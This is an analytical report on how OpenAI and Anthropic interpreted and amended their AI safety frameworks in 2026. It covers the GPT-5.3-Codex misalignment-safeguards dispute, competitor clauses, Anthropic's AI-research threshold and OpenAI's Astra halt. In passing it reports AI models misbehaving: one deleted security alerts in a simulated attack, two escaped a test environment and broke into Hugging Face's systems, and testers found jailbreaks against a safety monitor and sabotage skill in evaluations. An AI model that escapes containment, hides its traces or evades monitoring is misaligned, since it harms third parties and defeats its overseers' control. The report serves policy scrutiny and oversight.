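The framework leaves thresholds to "holistic judgment" and gives no figure for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides what the framework covers in doubtful cases, but nobody is specifically responsible for deciding what an unclear requirement means.

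The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex illustrate how much room for interpretation "sufficiently minimize" leaves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against a monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and found six that worked fully and 14 that worked partly. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, partly because it had other defences, and the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. These conclusions may be right, but the framework has no standard that an outsider could use to disprove them.

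### The decision to treat the model as High

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses. OpenAI used three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real weaknesses in web applications, and a "cyber range" of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the warning level on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

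OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It regards success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks lack the active defences of real ones. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, which Irregular, an outside security company, ran on it. With so much left to holistic judgment, OpenAI could have used this evidence to declare the model below the threshold.

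This was a strict reading, and it led OpenAI to restrict access to the model. OpenAI did not at first offer the model through its API, and it sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Customers who often used the most sensitive hacking functions had to verify their identity. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of violating its framework but praised this strict reading, arguing that a company should treat a model as High unless it knows the model is below High.

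OpenAI had also said in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It therefore had more than two months to work out what the High label would require.

### The disputed text

For models that are High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column of the framework's table of tracked categories includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model that is good at hacking and that many OpenAI employees use at work could attack the company's own systems.

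The entry in the column beside it describes the risks, mostly from people who might use the model to attack others. Its last sentence, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", concerns models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's accusation that the High label required the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI had already responded in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which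 it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had.

In the table of research categories, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken alone, those words would cover GPT-5.3-Codex on two grounds, because OpenAI also treated it as High in biology. They would also cover earlier models that were High only in biology, beginning with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. But the entry is about long-range autonomy, so it probably refers to models that have that ability as well as a High rating. OpenAI also headed the column "Potential response", which makes it doubtful that the report was mandatory.

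| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Loss of control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Heading of the safeguards column | "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" | OpenAI's, slightly |
| Entry for long-range autonomy | A misalignment report for High or Critical models | Unclear |
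| Appendix on misalignment | Lack of autonomy as one way to meet the requirement | The Midas Project's |

The appendix is the best evidence for the Midas Project's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading this claim would be useless, since a model without long-range autonomy would not need the safeguards, and OpenAI could not make the claim about a model with it. The list makes more sense if OpenAI must make a case that it has dealt with misalignment for every High cybersecurity model, and can cite lack of autonomy in that case. OpenAI also wrote other conditions, such as "for external deployment", directly into the column of safeguards, where it could have added one about autonomy.

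OpenAI's reading still has some support. The framework requires safeguards that minimise "the associated risk", and if that risk exists only when a model has long-range autonomy, a model without it has no such risk to minimise. Zach Stein-Perlman was also unsure about the requirement well before the dispute. He wrote in an April 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

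Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz agreed. Stein-Perlman's footnote suggests they overstated their case, but it also means the problem had been public for ten months when OpenAI "recently realized" it was there. The Midas Project therefore has a strong fallback argument that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

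### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading of the requirement, it needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone for long periods. When OpenAI announced version 2 of the framework, it said it was working on advanced evaluations for the research categories, including long-range autonomy, but set no date. Ten months later, according to the system card, OpenAI still had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to "lean on proxy evaluations".

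The system card names one such proxy, TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that the model scored 77.3% on the test's second version, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Since OpenAI had not set a threshold, nobody outside the company can tell what score would have counted as evidence of autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

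Other results in the system card cast some doubt on that conclusion. OpenAI itself said the cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulated attack, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored them, and deleted the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert misbehaviour but more skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It noted that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

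None of this proves long-range autonomy. The model had instructions to attack in the cyber range and to commit sabotage in Apollo's tests, and Apollo's tasks were short. It also failed the hardest scenarios for evading defences. But the evidence is mixed enough that the conclusion depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

The two abilities are also hard to separate. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating an attack from start to finish, and OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. The definitions are not identical, since a quick attack on a single target might not need a long sequence of actions. Still, OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason to add safeguards and uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to leave them out.

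Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the cautious rule to both. The framework does not set that rule for research categories, so departing from it was not a clear breach. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have needed stronger evidence. It would have been expected to show the model's lack of autonomy with evaluations of long-range autonomy before relying on it, and a few proxies would probably not have been enough.

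OpenAI could instead have tried to show that it supervised the model well. By the release, it had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months, but its monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. That was candid, because the framework's appendix lists after-the-fact monitoring as a possible safeguard, and the company could have argued that it already met the requirement.

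OpenAI chose the less demanding reading for its own pending release when a stricter and better-supported one was available. This was lenient self-interpretation, so the finding is "easier path taken". The evidence does not show a breach, because OpenAI's reading is strained but possible. OpenAI also disclosed its reading in the system card on release day, which allowed critics to challenge it within days.

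### California's response and the argument in July 2026

SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project therefore alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

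The legal claim also depends on which document the law requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI identifies a separate, undated document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. If that document was already in force in February, breaching the Preparedness Framework might not have violated SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's research, adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

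Critics returned to the argument in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. Johnston recalled OpenAI's February defence, said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now.

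The incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not involved. Models can improve a lot in five months, so OpenAI's judgement in February could have been correct. Johnston's question is more pressing for the newer models. OpenAI was already treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. If that model also had long-range autonomy, then even under OpenAI's reading, the company would need misalignment safeguards before using it internally at large scale. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly introduced these safeguards, but the public evidence is inconclusive. The attack alone does not show that the requirement applied, because a model can escape from a test without being in large-scale internal use.

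OpenAI responded more strictly to another autonomy problem. That month, it reported that it had paused internal access to a model designed for very long autonomous work after noticing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

OpenAI took longer to address the wording. In February it promised to make its intended meaning "more explicit in future versions" of the framework, and in August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".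 By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment. The Midas Project had wanted measures of this sort, although describing current practice is weaker than requiring it.

Adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column would settle what the sentence means. It would not help much with the next model unless OpenAI also set a threshold for autonomy and decided what to do when its tests could not rule out that a model had reached it.

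## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the clauses that depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a company change its safeguards or plans based on what rival developers do. By April 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had one as an exception to their normal rules. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy around the same reasoning. It dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors.

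### How a competitor clause works

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what everyone else is already creating. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a dangerous virus. People whom a careful company turns away can use the rival's model instead, so the careful company's safeguards prevent less harm, while still costing money and inconveniencing legitimate biologists. The company could then relax them without adding much marginal risk, even though the rival's release has not reduced the absolute risk of the company's own model, which counts all the harm that model could do.

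OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

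Anthropic's clause was in a footnote that remained in version 2.1 of its policy. The clause allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and was putting the world at serious risk. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival would pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI needed confirmation. Anthropic also did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

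Other companies use the same reasoning less directly. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model is less likely to reach a threshold if similar tools already exist.

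No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to say so if they used theirs, so the lack of any announcement is reasonable evidence that neither has. Meta has no separate clause to invoke, because comparison with other tools is part of every decision about its thresholds.

### How two companies could lower their safeguards step by step

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B offer equally capable models, and each model fails to refuse 1% of requests for help with a weapon. Every year 1,000 people seek such help, and they all use whichever model is easier to fool, so 10 of them get it. Each company allows itself to loosen its safeguards if that would help no more than 10 extra people, a number it considers negligible.

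| Step | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | People who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| B loosens | 1% | 2% | 20 |
| A loosens | 3% | 2% | 30 |
| B loosens | 3% | 4% | 40 |
| A loosens | 5% | 4% | 50 |
| B loosens | 5% | 6% | 60 |

Neither company ever breaks its own rule, yet six times as many people get help, because each company measures its next step from the level its rival has just created rather than from where they both began.

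OpenAI's "more protective" condition would prevent this if both companies adopted it. B could not take the first step, because a failure rate of 2% is less protective than A's 1%. The condition is much weaker if only A adopts it, because A could still weaken its safeguards after B did, as long as they remained more protective than B's. If B went to 6%, A could go to 5%.

The condition about overall risk might stop it sooner. If attackers always choose the weaker model, A's move from 1% to 5% lets no additional attackers succeed, because all 60 were already using B. But if attackers try both models and the safeguards fail independently, the number who succeed rises from about 69 to 107. OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase was "meaningful", because the framework gives no figure.

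### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic summarised its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept risks acceptable. That wording appeared in version 2.1 and again in version 2.2, the last before the rewrite.

In version 3.0, Anthropic divided its safety measures into those it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

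| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for its own models | Keep absolute risk acceptable | Carry out the company's plan, and explain why benefits justify the remaining risk |
| Safeguards not ready | Use equivalent interim measures, restrict the model or pause training | Delay only in the situations listed in an appendix |
| Role of rivals | An exception in a footnote | Part of the main argument, and of every promise to delay |
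| Who approves a decision to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation for the weapons threat it already guards against. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is wider for models that could help an expert team create something far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal or jailbreak such a model. This would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more uses.

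The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that not even a malicious chief executive could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are for ambitious security research, alignment assessments, better tests of its safeguards, and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical development work and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic could complete all of these projects and still fall short of what it considers safe.

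Two new kinds of document accompany the plan. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself on. Anthropic can change these goals, although it will "strive to avoid" making one easier just because it is about to miss it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover the dangers of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and whether the benefits justify the risk.

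Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment. Reviews in other cases are voluntary, although Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews.

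### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A lists three situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. In the third case, a competitor has adopted a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

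Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to finish highly capable models. Two of the rivals have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. The first situation doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead. The second situation doesn't apply either, because one rival with poor safeguards is enough to rule it out, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay, however weak its own safeguards were.

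Anthropic promises to keep up with careful rivals, the reverse of OpenAI's promise to stay safer than a careless one. Anthropic also has a procedural check that OpenAI lacks. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little risk it would add, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation.

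The first situation may also be rare. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that it was changing its policy before this had happened.

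In the post announcing the change, Anthropic also reported that its thresholds had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a more powerful model exists by the time they finish.

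Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But uncertain results made a weak case for action, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The protections Anthropic expected to need at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to put in place. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

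Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to replace fixed tests with broader arguments, but a poor reason to abandon the pause, because Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway when it was unsure. The case against the pause therefore depends on the claim that stopping while rivals continue would do more harm than good. That claim is plausible for a pause that might last years while the company waits for security nobody knows how to build, but less convincing for a pause of a few months to finish work already under way.

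### The objections

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) lists the statement as a publication of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group chaired by Max Tegmark. Its central charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November,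 according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety.

The organisers are right about the pause. Whether dropping it made Anthropic more dangerous depends on what its rivals would have done during a pause, and the number of signatures is not evidence of what they would have done.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, the country could resume research, as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland's argument implies that a competitor clause is wrong to treat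 rivals' behaviour as fixed, because a company's or country's restraint might change it.

Amodei's own theory gives the objection some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract the same staff and customers. He thinks this effect is very strong, and if he is right, a pause might spread too. But a competitor that copied a pause could lose billions of dollars and its place in the race, whereas it would give up little by copying a testing programme. Good practices probably do spread, but least reliably when they are expensive to copy.

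### Better information, on the company's terms

Anthropic offered to tell the public more in exchange for weaker promises to stop, and it has partly done so. By April it had finished two Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some security research projects. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports a more impressive result on jailbreaks. Anthropic had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a method of finding them that matched everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, and had only "moderate confidence" of success. It judged that it had met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This was Anthropic's own assessment, but it published the goal, the deadline and the method of comparison for others to examine.

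The Risk Reports have also led to outside criticism that earlier versions of the policy did not require. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact one of these reviews, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions. The review was voluntary, and its terms were weaker than those of a required review, in which the reviewer can publish anything that is not confidential. A reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften the criticism in advance.

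METR had far more access for its second review, but could publish much less of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is both a legitimate safety concern and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. They do at least know that the evidence exists and that METR's overall conclusions about risk are its own.

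### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. It explains three of the updates as follows:

- Version 3.1, 2 April: Anthropic clarified the threshold for AI research, and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.
- Version 3.2, 29 April: The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers.
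- Version 3.3, 26 May: Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to "better track the threat model", and changed when it must publish updates on individual models.

The statement about pausing in version 3.1 gave Anthropic no new duty. Version 3.2 was an improvement because the company's management no longer had sole control over whether to seek criticism. By version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This gives readers some idea of its intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, reject it and still be compliant.

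Version 3.4 also differs from version 3.0 in some less prominent ways. Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it, which is stricter. But it originally promised complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to complain if the public version hides too much. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

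### The research threshold, from "less than 2" to "met"

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic has to establish about a threshold. The new research threshold applies only "if we determine" that AI has reached it, so uncertainty now favours the company, whereas under version 2.2 it counted against the company.

In version 3.1, Anthropic gave two ways to reach this threshold. The first is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. As in the 2024 version, doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year.

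In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

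The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have misled most readers about how close the company was. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

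The estimate was so close to the threshold that Anthropic would have found it very hard to show it was far enough below, as the old policy required. Under the new policy, it could reasonably decide that the threshold had not been met. The finding for August is therefore "not shown". The lenient result came mostly from the amendment rather than from how Anthropic read the amended text.

The threshold may also have become harder to reach shortly before the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Zinner's account of the current policy includes a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without significant help from AI. If the rate must be double both figures, the addition can only raise the threshold. Anthropic did not mention it in describing versions 3.2 and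 3.3, so it probably arrived with version 3.4, a week before the cut-off. The change may have a good technical reason, such as preventing a false alarm after an unusually fast year. The evidence does not show that it changed the result.

Any advantage was short-lived. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in documents for its share sale, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly met it, so this was a strict reading of "observe or expect".

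The disclosure could have been more open. Two days later, Zinner found no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not specify which future models the company means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose such things to investors, which it would not have under a voluntary policy alone.

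### A delay the policy did not require

On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

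Only a month earlier, Anthropic had seemed unwilling to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale documents that it would accept embedded outside evaluators but would carry out the rest of its proposed slowdown only if the whole industry did.

No public evidence suggests that any situation in Appendix A required the delay. Anthropic went further than its text demanded, which counts against the idea that flexible wording always leads to the easiest course. Still, outsiders can check little about a delay like this. Anthropic had not published a start date for the training, so they cannot confirm that it lost six weeks. Under the old policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards met a written standard, whereas this one lasts until Anthropic decides that it has done enough.

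Amodei also made a promise that is easier to define. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström found it almost laughably small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations to improve itself to a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

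The delay also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, yet his company managed it without its competitors doing the same. Anthropic could therefore have kept a firm promise to pause for a limited time, even if it was right not to promise a pause that might last indefinitely.

### Does it matter that Anthropic changed the text openly?

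Version 3.0 was an open amendment, and Anthropic did not claim that the old promise had always been conditional on its rivals. The finding for the AI research threshold is also "threshold redefined". Anthropic admitted that the old threshold, automating a junior researcher's work, was becoming hard to rule out, and two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a much higher one. It kept part of the old requirement in another form, since its Risk Reports must still assess whether a model could sabotage the company's work.

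An open amendment is better than a lenient reading because critics can see what changed. They compared Anthropic's two texts on the day it published the second one, whereas in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex people had to argue about what OpenAI's sentence had meant. Amendment also requires the board's approval, which interpretation does not.

Openly rewriting a promise is more honest than misreading it, but the result can be the same for someone relying on it. The pause was meant to hold even when it became a burden. If a company can withdraw such a promise as soon as it expects the burden to be too great, the promise is mainly a statement of what the company currently intends.

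The difference would matter more if Anthropic had to wait before an amendment took effect. It only has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. With a 90-day notice period, the promise to pause would have remained in force until 25 May 2026. Anthropic would have had to apply it to every model it trained or released before then, and critics would have had three months to argue for keeping it.

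## OpenAI's Astra: what "halt further development" required

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company must "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. It stopped only some of its work on Astra and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI was strict about whether Astra was Critical, but it had never published a Critical standard for safeguards, so it was largely free to decide what would end the halt.

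### The 2023 limits and the 2025 changes

OpenAI (2023) first set limits of this kind in a "beta" version of the framework. The company would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would score the model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

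Despite these limits, OpenAI could still release a model with critical hacking ability if safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted customers, brought its score down to medium. But OpenAI would have had to show that the safeguarded model gave no more help than the definition of medium in cybersecurity allowed, which was roughly making a hacker twice as fast at key tasks.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels. It also began to assess each safeguard separately instead of rerunning its capability tests on models with safeguards, a method it now called "flawed".

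| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Only if the risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the risk is "high" or below after safeguards | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Exemption from the development limit | "Safety-enhancing development" | None stated |
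| Critical hacking ability (first route) | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk with its own critical level | Outside the framework |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Independent testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |

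Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split AI safety and security experts. It contrasted the old limit of "medium risk" with the new competitor clause, which covers even Critical models. The contrast is a little unfair, because the old limit applied after safeguards and the new clause has conditions. Still, OpenAI had replaced a defined limit with one that depends on its own view of what is sufficient.

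In 2023, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would have been rated critical. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the framework after deciding that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to the company's usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Since then, no degree of persuasive ability has been able to trigger a halt under the framework.

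One of the changes made the framework stricter. Hardly any model could break into "all software projects", so under the first route OpenAI could have put off a critical rating in cybersecurity almost indefinitely. A model can meet the 2025 wording much more easily, and that wording was in force when OpenAI had to classify Astra.

### The question in July

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI should already have stopped developing them.

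A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that on a plain reading the models had met the threshold. But Johnston also thought "all severity levels" was open to dispute, because it might require a more serious flaw than those the models had used, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. This doubt affects only the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and the attack a "novel" strategy, and OpenAI defines neither word in the framework. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that OpenAI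 needed to explain how the threshold worked if the attack did not meet it.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the unreleased model in the July incident had not received that rating. There is not enough public evidence to determine whether it should have, so the finding is "not shown".

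There is some reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement of its models at the time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and said so publicly the next day. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework, although the framework uses the word "halt".

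OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Together, the two posts show which work stopped.

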